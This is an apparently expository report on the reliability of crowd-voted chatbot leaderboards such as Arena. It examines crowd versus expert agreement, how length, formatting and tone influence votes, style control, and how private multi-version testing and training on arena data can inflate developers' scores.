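The results for crowdworkers are often poor. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares crowd and expert ratings of summaries. Alpha was 0.02 for coherence, 0.06 for relevance and −0.35 for consistency with the source. Experts gave high marks for consistency, so a crowd that marked more severely throughout could produce the negative alpha without preferring inaccurate summaries.

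The difference also appears when the task is to label texts rather than rate their quality. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) draws on labelling tasks from 14 research papers. Crowdworkers' agreement with the other human coders averaged 0.20, compared with 0.33 for language models.

Experts also notice faults other than factual errors. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) examines replies to people describing personal troubles. For 48% of the replies that experts considered dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought the reply showed understanding or validated the person's feelings. Crowdworkers saw a strong attempt to interpret the person's feelings in 50% of another set of conversations, while experts saw one in 20%.

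Averaging several ratings removes some of the disagreement between raters, but it cannot correct a mistake that most of them make. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers assessed 900 chatbot answers, with about five assessments per answer. A single worker's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32, but OpenAI's o3 model reached 0.58 with the average of all the workers, so the averages contained a signal that individual ratings obscured. Where the workers and o3 disagreed, the researchers usually sided with o3, suspecting that the workers had lacked knowledge or time.

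Expert judgment has limits too. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) paid five specialists, mostly in computer science, to rank long research reports from six AI systems. Two specialists gave the same verdict on only 55% of pairs, although this rises to 83% if cases where one called a tie and the other preferred one report count as half an agreement. Agreement was lower when the systems were close in quality. Much of the disagreement seems to come from different ideas of what makes a good report, since one specialist gave most weight to relevance and coverage and another to whether the citations supported the claims.

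The specialists' overall rankings also did not show their views on particular qualities. These rankings agreed with an automatic measure of coverage in only 25% of pairs, but when the researchers asked about coverage directly, agreement rose to about 60%.

Such judgments are expensive. The specialists earned $31 an hour on average and spent 45 to 50 minutes on each set of three reports, which gives three pairwise results. At that rate, the 1,000 votes that Arena requires before it lists a model would take about 260 hours and cost about $8,000. Hwang and colleagues recommend using deep experts only when the evaluation needs them, because people with more general knowledge of the field may better represent ordinary users.

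### How well Arena votes match expert votes

The best direct evidence for the reliability of Arena's crowd comes from the site's founders. LMSYS randomly chose 160 comparisons between GPT-4-Turbo and a weaker model, either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. Berkeley graduate students then judged the same answers without knowing which model had written them. They were told to check facts with a search engine, and spent three to five minutes on each comparison.

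The visitors' votes matched the experts' votes 73% to 83% of the time. The experts matched each other 79% to 90% of the time, and LMSYS concluded that the visitors' votes were of decent quality. It attributed most of the experts' disagreements to prompts with no single right answer. The visitors' agreement with the experts was 5 to 10 percentage points lower, mainly because visitors made mistakes and overlooked factual errors.

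These percentages look less impressive when compared with the agreement expected by chance. GPT-4-Turbo won most comparisons regardless of who judged them, so two people who usually voted for it would often agree even if neither had read the answers. The last column gives this chance agreement, assuming no ties.

| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Judges | Measured agreement | Agreement expected by chance |
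|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | Visitors and first expert | 73% | 75% |
| Llama-2-13B | Visitors and second expert | 78% | 73% |
| Llama-2-13B | The two experts | 90% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Visitors and first expert | 74% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Visitors and second expert | 83% | 71% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | The two experts | 79% | 76% |

In comparisons between GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13B, the visitors did little better than chance at identifying the ones GPT-4-Turbo had lost. They did better in the comparisons involving GPT-3.5-Turbo, where they agreed with the second expert more often than the first expert did. The samples are small, so differences of a few points mean little.

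The visitors still identified the better model in both cases, which is the main purpose of a ranking, but they underestimated its lead. GPT-4-Turbo won 81% of its comparisons with Llama-2-13B according to the visitors, and 89% and 87% according to the two experts. Against GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figures were 76%, 83% and 89%. By the Bradley–Terry formula, GPT-4-Turbo's lead was between 66 and 167 points larger in the experts' votes than in the visitors' votes on the same answers, which is roughly what would be expected if the visitors missed errors.

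High average agreement can also hide much lower agreement on difficult questions. Suppose visitors agree with experts on 85% of ordinary prompts, which make up four-fifths of a test, but on only 50% of the hard ones. The overall figure is

0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 50% = 78%

This is within the range LMSYS measured, even though the votes on hard prompts do not indicate which answer experts would choose. LMSYS did not report agreement by prompt difficulty, and it did not test two models of similar strength, which may differ only on hard prompts.

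### How the choice of participants changes a ranking

Raters can also disagree without anyone making a mistake. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries in late 2023 and had them talk to 21 chatbots. Some conversations could be about anything, while others had to be about the person's values or a controversial subject. Participants saw up to four answers to their opening message, without the models' names, and rated each on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

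The ranking depended on who took part. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than overall. The smallest Llama 2 model fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model rose seven in Africa. Some of these differences must be due to chance, because the regional groups were small. When Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 100 participants, the order of the top ten models changed considerably from one draw to the next.

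The overall ranking was also very different from Arena's. Zephyr, an open model with only 7 billion parameters, came fourth, just ahead of GPT-4-Turbo. This apparent parity does not necessarily mean that people judged badly. Many of the conversations were about religion, abortion or personal relationships, where there may be no correct answer. The researchers had also told every model to keep its answers to 50 words, which left little room to show greater knowledge. Zephyr did especially well on controversial subjects and less well when people could ask about anything.

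No model was most people's first choice. Among the American participants, the most popular model had a 45% chance of being someone's first choice when it appeared with three others, compared with 25% for a model with no advantage.

Before the conversations, the participants rated the importance of factual, fluent and helpful answers at nearly 90 out of 100 on average. These ratings were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for choosing particular answers. A survey showing that users care about accuracy is therefore poor evidence that their votes reward it.

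### Rising standards among Arena voters

The same raters can also become harder to satisfy. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. It included only models whose versions stayed fixed, so a new release could not explain a change in the votes on a given pair of models.

For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. It rose in all 14 pairs that had many votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Harder questions explain little of this, since the share still rose by 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts. Individual voters, as far as network addresses could identify them, became harsher over time. People who arrived later were also harsher from their first vote.

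In 2024 the stronger model won about two-thirds of the votes that had a winner, with no upward or downward trend. Chen and colleagues cannot tell whether people had come to expect more or were examining answers more closely. If closer reading were the main cause, the stronger model's share would probably have risen, because the weaker model should have more errors to find. The steady share is therefore weak evidence of higher expectations.

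Higher standards can still make two models look closer together if "both are bad" counts as half a win for each. A rise in these votes like the one in the 14 pairs would then lower the stronger model's win rate by about 1.3 percentage points, or roughly 9 points of score, with no change in either model. The effect is small, but larger than the 7-point gap between the top two models in November 2026. Excluding votes without a winner avoids this effect.

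The data end in August 2024, and Arena's later figures show "both are bad" votes becoming less common among the best models. The models may since have improved faster than expectations rose. Chen and colleagues suggest keeping some unchanged models in the test permanently, so that the organiser can measure how far standards have shifted and correct for it. When they tried this on 18 models, estimating the shift from votes on other models' pairs, the average monthly rise in "both are bad" votes fell from 1.40 points to 0.19.

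## How length, formatting and tone win votes

A voter can see at a glance that one answer is longer, has headings or opens with a friendly sentence, but judging accuracy takes more work. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied votes from Compar:IA, a comparison site run by the French government, where the median answer has 691 tokens. Reading two answers of that length takes three or four minutes, so a voter in a hurry may rely on length, formatting and tone instead. Votes cast this way probably helped the 2023 models that had copied ChatGPT's layout and tone.

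### Longer answers

In ordinary use, longer answers win more votes. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) reports that, in blind comparisons inside the company's own chat application, an answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time and an answer 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%, with ties counted in the total. The longer answers may have covered more of the subject, and the wordiest models may also have been among the best, so these figures don't show that people like length for its own sake.

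In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of length from that of content. They had GPT-4o answer 100 one-sentence questions from Arena. GPT-4o then rewrote each answer to be longer while changing nothing else, and shortened that longer version again, so that both the long and the short version had been rewritten. Three people compared each pair, and the majority decided.

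The longer version won only 33.7% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie or split decision. A majority vote exaggerates a shared leaning, so single voters would choose the longer version about 39% of the time. The judges were unanimous on only about one pair in six, which suggests that their dislike of the longer versions was mild. The rewriting was meant to add words without adding information, so the experiment tested padding. People may still prefer a longer answer if it contains more information.

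### Headings, lists and bold text

Chatbots usually format their answers in Markdown, simple symbols that a website turns into headings, lists and bold text. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of answers from a dataset used to train reward models. When only one answer in a pair had a list-like structure, human annotators chose it 65.5% of the time.

The preference for structure was stronger when the answers were meant to have the same content. In the experiment, reward models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, and people chose it equally often, which corresponds to about 80% for individual voters. The researchers suggest that people notice a feature more when little else differs between the answers.

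Technical vocabulary had the opposite result. In the ordinary pairs, answers with jargon beat answers without it 54.4% of the time, perhaps because jargon is common in expert answers. But when GPT-4o rewrote plain answers in technical language, people chose the technical version only 20.9% of the time. A feature can therefore be associated with winning ordinary votes even when people dislike it.

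Formatting can also depend on how an organiser connects a model to the site. In Scale AI's comparisons, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often returned plain text because Scale AI used their raw output and did not ask for Markdown. Adjusting the scores for Markdown alone moved o3 from ninth place to fifth. A one-line instruction to use Markdown might have had a similar effect, so those four places probably had little to do with ability.

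### Friendliness and flattery

Voters also tend to prefer a warm tone. Arena's *Sentiment Control* used a language model to sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a 64% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 100 rating points.

Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative, and even very negative answers beat them 54% of the time. Arena suggests that very negative answers did well because of requests such as "Roast me", where the visitor wanted an insulting answer and the tone was part of doing the task well. Friendly answers may also be better in other ways, and the analysis did not separate the effect of tone from those other differences.

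An answer can be friendly without flattery, which means agreeing with users or praising them. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested flattery on 100 questions that expressed an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. GPT-4o rewrote the answers to validate the user's view without going "over the top". People chose the flattering version about half the time, so mild flattery brought no overall advantage. Language models acting as judges chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time. The test covered only single answers, and flattery might have a different effect over a long conversation.

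### How style control works

Arena's organisers introduced style control in August 2024 to estimate how models would rank if their answers were equally long and equally formatted. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) sets out the method:

1. Count the tokens, headings, bold passages and list items in each answer.
2. For each feature, divide the difference between the two answers by their sum. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens then differ by 2%, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 33%. Rescale the results so that one unit is one standard deviation.
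3. Add these four differences, z₁ to z₄, to the Bradley–Terry regression, and estimate their coefficients together with the models' scores.
4. Publish the scores, which now describe a comparison in which all four differences are zero.

The formula in step 3 is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βA − βB + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

where βA and βB are the models' scores and each γ is the coefficient of one style feature. LMSYS estimated 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival, and otherwise equal, would therefore win 56% of the time.

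Suppose model A wins 60% of its comparisons with model B, and its answers are always one standard deviation ahead on all four features. The natural logarithm of its odds, 60 to 40, is 0.405. Subtracting the style terms gives its adjusted lead:

| | Logarithm of the odds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A's lead in the votes | 0.405 | 70 points |
| Part attributed to length | 0.249 | 43 points |
| Part attributed to formatting | 0.074 | 13 points |
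| A's lead with style held equal | 0.082 | 14 points |

If both models wrote in the same style, A should win 52% of comparisons instead of 60%. The votes between A and B aren't enough to estimate this, because A's answers are always longer and more heavily formatted, so the effect of style can't be separated from the effect of quality. The regression estimates the style coefficients from comparisons in which the style differences vary, then applies them to every pair.

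### How Arena's rankings moved

The adjustment separated some models that had appeared equal. Before it, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, smaller versions of two companies' main models, shared sixth place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

| Model | Rank on all prompts, before and after | Rank on hard prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
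| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant style factor, but the small coefficients for formatting may understate its effect. Long answers tend to contain more lists and headings, so when the regression includes both length and formatting, most of their shared effect is attributed to length. Leaving length out raises the coefficient for lists from 0.031 to 0.111. For some models, formatting mattered more than length. Adjusting for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 14th, while adjusting for Markdown alone moved it to 8th.

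### Style and votes on Compar:IA

Zilinskas and colleagues applied a similar method to 137,293 French-language votes that had a winner. Their main analysis of formatting covered 116 models. They measured only the text that the voter could have seen when voting, and they added features that Arena does not adjust for, including readability, sentence length and variety of vocabulary. They measured variety as the share of different words in each 50-word stretch, averaged over the answer.

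The table shows how much the odds of winning rose with each standard deviation increase in a feature, after accounting for which models wrote the answers. The last column uses only the 127,092 votes with complete measurements.

| Feature | Tested alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
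| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Variety of vocabulary | – | – | +16.8% |

Bold text and varied vocabulary were most consistently associated with winning. The effects were modest, since an 11% rise in the odds turns an even contest into a 52.6% win rate. Lists lost nearly all their apparent advantage once the regression included the other features. Readability contributed little. Varied vocabulary may partly reflect specific, informative content rather than style.

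Length mattered mainly when answers were short. Each standard deviation of extra length raised the odds of winning by 44.6% among answers shorter than the median, but by only 6.3% among longer ones. This fits the padding experiment, because a short answer is more likely to leave out something useful.

Bold text raised the odds of winning by 15.8% when the user had sent one message, but by only 3.1% when the user had sent more. The figure for vocabulary hardly changed. Voters may depend less on layout once they have seen more of each model's work. But users decide whether to continue, so the two groups of conversations may differ in other ways.

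Adjusting for all the features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which uses heavy formatting, fell 48 places, and the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43. On the site's live leaderboard in July 2026, switching on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. The underlying scores changed less dramatically than the rankings. Adjusting for formatting alone reversed the predicted winner in only 5.3% of the recorded comparisons, so many of the models must have had similar scores.

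Zilinskas and colleagues then checked whether adjusting the rankings brought them closer to measures of ability that do not use votes. The table shows how closely each version of the ranking correlated with two of these benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Models compared | Unadjusted | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of ability | 38 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
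| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 32 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 |

Adjusting for formatting lowered the ranking's correlation with all seven benchmarks, and the full adjustment lowered it with six. None of the changes was statistically clear, and the seven results aren't independent because they come from the same list of models. Still, the results don't support the idea that the adjusted ranking is a better guide to ability. The comparison with the Epoch index could not test the most striking moves in the ranking because it didn't include GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium.

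### Whether style is bias or quality

Style control can correct too little because it removes only the effects of features that the organiser measures. When Arena added emoji and tone to the adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 fell, while Claude 3.7 rose. Until then, any votes that Grok-3 and the Llama 4 version had won by being cheerful had counted as votes for substance. Meta had customised that version of Llama 4 "to optimize for human preference", according to an Arena statement quoted by Willison (2025). The features Arena describes still do not include a confident tone, which can hide errors from raters.

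Style control can also overcorrect. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. A regression that attributes the extra votes to length underrates the model.

Scale AI's adjustment for loading time carries the same risk. Its users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they associated the wait with careful thought. But models that reason before answering are slower, and on difficult prompts the reasoning versions of Claude beat the ordinary ones. Adjusting for loading time alone moved the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh. If the extra reasoning improved its answers, the adjustment penalised the model for that improvement.

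When two answers contain the same information, a voter who prefers the one with clearer structure may be choosing the more useful one. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies in which headings, emphasis and similar cues helped people remember and apply what they were learning.

Voters also seem to care whether formatting suits the request. On Compar:IA, code blocks raised the odds of winning by 13.1% on programming tasks and lowered them by 6.1% on writing tasks, although the researchers sorted the tasks with rough keyword rules. A single coefficient for all prompts would miss this difference. In August 2025, Arena noticed that style affected votes on web-search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. It made unadjusted scores the default for its search leaderboard while it studied the question.

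*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,168 blind comparisons from medicine, in which clinicians chose between two answers and rated both on several qualities. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted the choice slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did (0.59 versus 0.55, on a scale where 0 means no predictive value). All the features together reached only 0.73, so the two groups must overlap a good deal.

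Elhassan and colleagues treat the first group as surface features, but completeness is a real merit in medical advice. The clinicians also chose the answer they had rated less accurate in only 2.1% of comparisons. In another 37% they had rated the two answers equally accurate, so presentation could decide the vote. However, the same person gave both the ratings and the vote, so preference may have influenced the ratings.

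Whether the raw or the adjusted score is more useful depends partly on how a person will use the model. Someone who will read its answers as the model writes them may find the raw score more useful, because layout and tone are part of what they get. A company that can set the format with an instruction may learn more from the adjusted score. Both scores may be too high if a model wins votes through an unmeasured habit, such as sounding certain, so they should not be read as upper and lower limits on its quality.

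## How repeated entries and training on arena data raise leaderboard scores

A company that knows length, layout and tone win votes can search for the version of its model that voters like best. On Arena, it can privately enter many versions, compare their scores and release the highest-scoring one. It can also train on the prompts that visitors send. Either method can raise a model's score more than it improves the model for other uses.

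### Why the best of many scores is too high

An Arena score is an estimate, and chance moves it up or down by a few points. A model entered once is as likely to score too high as too low. But a company that enters several versions and publishes only the highest score will usually publish one that chance has raised.

This happens even if the versions are identical. Let F(x) be the probability that one version's measured score is below x. The best of N independent scores is below x only if all N of them are, which has probability F(x)^N. That is smaller than F(x), so the best score tends to be higher than a single score. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the expected result is

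best score = true score + c × standard error

where the standard error is the typical size of the chance error and c depends only on the number of versions. It is 0.56 for 2 versions, 1.54 for 10, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. With 27 equal versions and a standard error of 10 points, the best should therefore score about 20 points too high. On the November 2026 leaderboard, only 34 points separated first place from fifteenth.

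More votes reduce the error. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) calculates that the standard error for evenly matched models is about 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes. The table applies this formula to the 1,000 votes that Arena now requires before it lists a model, and to the 3,000 that it used as its standard in 2025.

| Equal versions tested | Expected excess with 1,000 votes each | Expected excess with 3,000 votes each |
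|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

Most of the gain comes from the first ten or so versions.

### Private versions before a release

*The Leaderboard Illusion* came mostly from researchers at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on Arena. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer comparisons than its rivals. When they asked Arena's organisers about this, they learned that some companies were testing several private versions of their models at once.

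Arena left private models out of its published data, so the researchers looked for them on the site. Between January and March 2025, they used a script to collect 5,864 comparisons and ask each anonymous model who had made it. The search should have had little effect on the rankings, because Arena discards votes from conversations that reveal a model's identity and the researchers had the script submit only ties.

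Researchers found 27 private models whose responses named Meta as their maker, 10 that named Google and 7 that named Amazon, but none from a university. Meta had 16 more on Arena's separate leaderboard for images. The counts are approximate because a model's response about its origin can be wrong. For example, some of Arena's own experimental systems gave their name as ChatGPT. The researchers could not identify the makers of another 14 models.

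Singh and colleagues describe private testing as an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. Arena replied that it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024, and that any developer could enter as many versions as the site had room for. It argued that large laboratories entered more because they develop more models. It also counted nine private models from Cohere in early 2025, two to three times as many as from OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues count six, and explain that Cohere had never tested privately before their study.

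Even if every company is allowed to test many models, a small laboratory with only one finished model cannot choose the best of 27. Its single entry may have to compete against a rival's luckiest or best-liked one. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, a company with weaker models on average overtook a stronger rival by choosing the best of several entries.

### How much the choice is worth

In March 2025, Cohere submitted two identical copies of its model Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the two scores' margins of error overlapped, and that the researchers had left these margins out although Arena had supplied them. The revised paper includes them, at about 21 points either way for each copy. With margins that wide, two identical models would differ by 17 points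 or more about one time in four.

Arena is therefore right that the result is ordinary noise, but a company that published only the better of two such scores would still gain about 6 points on average. In this case, it would have moved up four places.

Cohere also entered two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B. Each had done slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Chance would produce a 38-point gap only about 3% of the time, so Arena's voters probably preferred one version, even though both had been strong candidates in Cohere's own tests.

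The two sides argued most about the simulated gain. The paper originally put it at about 100 points for 10 private versions. Arena objected that this figure depended on an assumption about how much the versions varied, and that the assumption was not based on real Arena data. Arena calculated that a company would gain about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. In the revised paper, Singh and colleagues reduced their main estimate to about 50 points for 20 versions and added an appendix that separates identical versions from different ones.

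For 50 identical versions with 3,000 votes each, the appendix gives a gain of 17.7 points. That figure comes from a formula for the upper limit, and the exact expected gain is about 14 points. The two sides therefore differ by only a few points on how much luck alone raises a score.

The 50-point estimate is for versions that truly differ, and it depends on how much the researchers assume they differ. The next table shows what a company could expect from choosing the best of 27 versions with 3,000 votes each. The first column is the standard deviation of the versions' true scores, meaning the scores they would get with unlimited votes.

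| Spread of true scores | Winner's expected lead over the average version | Part that is real | Part that is luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 points | 0 points | 13 points |
| 10 points | 24 points | 17 points | 7 points |
| 20 points | 42 points | 38 points | 4 points |

Arena argued that any substantial gain must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best one. In the last row, 38 of the 42 points are real, which supports the first claim. But a true score on Arena measures only what Arena's voters prefer. If the 27 versions differ mainly in how cheerful they are, the company will find the one whose cheerfulness wins the most votes, and its lead will also count as real.

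Arena pointed out that the lucky part of the gain fades after a release because new votes keep arriving. If the published score combines votes from before and after the release, 3,000 new votes would halve the lucky part, from 13 points to about 6 in the first row. New votes from similar visitors would not reduce the real part, whether it came from better reasoning or more emoji.

Arena first responded publicly that it prevented companies from simply reporting their highest test score, because it published a score only for the model they released. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, objected that this missed the main point, since a company could release whichever version had scored highest. Willison wanted a footnote for each leading model giving the number of versions tested and all their scores.

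### Llama 4 Maverick

Most of the 27 private Meta models appeared shortly before the company released Llama 4 in April 2025. According to the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the model that Meta then listed publicly entered the leaderboard in second place. This was an experimental version that Meta had customised for human preference, not the Llama 4 Maverick that it released to the public.

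Anyone who chose Maverick because of its rank therefore got a different version from the one voters had rated. The ranked version probably won at least some of its votes through style, since it fell in the ranking when Arena adjusted for emoji and tone.

The scores of the 27 private versions are not public, so outsiders can't tell how much the second-place ranking came from choosing among versions, from the customisation, or from real improvements in Llama 4.

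### Prompts that come back

Many prompts on Arena are repeats, although its organisers expected visitors' new questions to protect the site from the leakage that affects fixed tests. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-message prompts that Arena had sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. On average, 20% of a month's prompts were duplicates or near-duplicates of others. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting near-duplicates.

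A company with December's prompts could therefore prepare for part of January's test, but exact repeats alone offer only a small advantage. If they make up 7.3% of the votes, and practice raises a model's win rate on them from 50% to 70%, its overall win rate would rise from 50% to 51.5%, which is worth about 10 leaderboard points. The real gain would probably be smaller because Arena also discards some votes on the most common prompts.

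The larger benefit may come from learning what kinds of things visitors ask. Singh and colleagues cite an earlier count of 33,000 Arena conversations, which included dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. A company could use such information to choose its mix of training data, or to generate similar prompts, without training on any actual Arena prompts.

Developers had unequal access to this information. A company that runs its own model receives every prompt Arena sends it, whereas a developer whose model runs on someone else's servers could ask Arena for only 20% of the votes involving that model. Developers also collect more prompts by testing more private versions. When Cohere went from one version to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

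Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Arena disputed a claim that open models received only 8.8%, and put the figure at 40.9%. Much of this dispute is about definitions, because the researchers reserve the term "open-source" for 41 models with more permissive licences, which received 8.9% of the data. Adding the open-weight models gives 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

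"The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports that a single model from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from the small company Reka. These are the highest daily values in samples of 100 to 152 comparisons, so they exaggerate the usual difference. Arena said it deliberately showed the best models more often, whichever company had made them, to give visitors a better experience.

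### What training on Arena data improved

Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model to estimate how much training on Arena conversations could help. All three copies had the same amount of training, but the share of Arena conversations in their training data differed. The rest of the data came from Cohere's own collection of general instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks.

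They then tested the three copies on Arena-Hard, 500 difficult prompts that Arena's organisers had selected from the site. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested the copies on the MMLU exam.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, a relative increase of 112%, which is worth about 200 points by the Bradley–Terry formula. Most of the increase came with the first 30% of Arena data. The researchers had not tried to find the best mixture, and they expect large companies to have much more data of this kind.

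Arena objected that the experiment did not involve its voters, because Arena-Hard uses a fixed list of prompts and a language model as the judge. Singh and colleagues justify using it by citing a 98.6% correlation between Arena-Hard results and Arena's human rankings. But that correlation comes from comparing many different models, and a test can rank models well yet exaggerate the effect of training on text that resembles the test. Language models acting as judges can also reward features that people don't, as they did with flattery. The 200 points are therefore poor evidence of how far the same training would move a model on the public leaderboard.

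The MMLU scores also need caution as evidence for Singh and colleagues' view that the training produced a gain specific to Arena. A multiple-choice exam does not measure whether a model explains code clearly or follows a complicated request, which Arena-Hard prompts ask it to do. A model can improve on real requests without learning any new facts. The experiment gives good evidence that Arena data can produce a large gain on Arena-like prompts with no gain in exam knowledge. Testing whether the gain carries over to other kinds of request would have required a second set of open-ended prompts from another source.

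### Arena's rules since the dispute

Cohere's summary for a general audience, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), lists five changes the researchers recommended. Arena called some of them constructive and published a revised policy within a month (LMArena, 2025).

| What the researchers proposed | What the May 2025 policy provides |
|---|---|
| Publish the scores of all versions, including private ones | Arena gives private results only to the developer |
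| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Developers may test several versions, with no fixed limit |
| Remove the weakest 30% of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models alike | Arena may retire a model after 3,000 votes if newer or cheaper ones have replaced it |
| Choose pairs of models to reduce uncertainty in the scores | New models and the top ten appear more often |
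| List every model that Arena has removed | Arena keeps a public list from June 2025 |

Arena has since moved towards giving each public model an equal chance of selection. It also agreed to release all the votes behind its public leaderboard from July 2025, so that outsiders can recalculate the scores.

Arena's main measure against selection is to label a new model's score "provisional" until the model has 2,000 fresh votes. The label applies only if the company tested more than 10 models in parallel before the release. With 27 equal versions and 3,000 votes each, adding 2,000 new votes to the old ones would reduce the expected excess only from 13 points to about 8. A company that tested exactly 10 versions could expect to gain about 10 points at first, but its model would get no label.

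The label also doesn't show how much the versions differed, so readers cannot use it to judge how far a company has adapted its model to Arena's voters. Singh and colleagues kept their main claims in the conference version of their paper, which came out after Arena replied.

### When one score does not fit the votes

Scores can mislead even if every company enters one model and nobody trains on Arena data. Giving each chatbot a single score assumes that leads add up. If model A is 50 points ahead of B and B is 50 points ahead of C, then A must be 100 points ahead of C, whether or not voters have ever compared A and C directly.

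Comparisons between models can fail if the mix of prompts changes after Arena removes one of them. Singh and colleagues found that the share of Arena prompts in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. They also found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing by the spring of 2025, although Arena listed only 47 as retired. The absent models' results therefore came from an older mix of prompts than the votes still being cast on other models.

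The researchers simulated the problem with four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind but 20% on the second. The comparisons began mostly with the first kind and shifted towards the second. When all four models stayed in the test, the scores reflected both periods. When D left halfway through, B kept its early wins and avoided most of its later losses, so it was ranked too high. The win rates are invented, so the simulation shows that removals can distort a ranking, but not whether or how much they have distorted Arena's.

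Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested the assumption on real votes. They suspected it would fail for closely related models. Two versions of one chatbot answer in mostly the same way, so a voter compares them on the few details that differ, and the better version should win fairly consistently. A choice between unrelated chatbots depends more on taste.

They used 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models from April 2023 to August 2024. Before looking at the votes, they sorted the pairs of models by how closely they were related. They then added a multiplier k to the usual formula:

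logarithm of the odds that A beats B = k × (A's score − B's score)

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that k is the same for every pair. Bakshi and colleagues set k to 1 for pairs of unrelated models and estimated it for the other pairs, leaving out ties. They repeated the analysis on a smaller set of votes from 2025.

| Relationship between the two models | k, 2023–24 votes | k, 2025 votes |
|---|---|---|
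| Versions of the same model | 1.37 | 1.24 |
| Different sizes from one generation | 1.26 | 1.15 |
| Other models from the same developer | 1.12 | 1.17 |

For two versions of one model, a predicted win rate of 70% would become 76%. The large version of Llama 3, for example, should have beaten the small one 60.3% of the time, based on their results against other models. It won 64.7% of their 7,797 direct comparisons with a winner, which raises its lead from about 73 rating points to 105.

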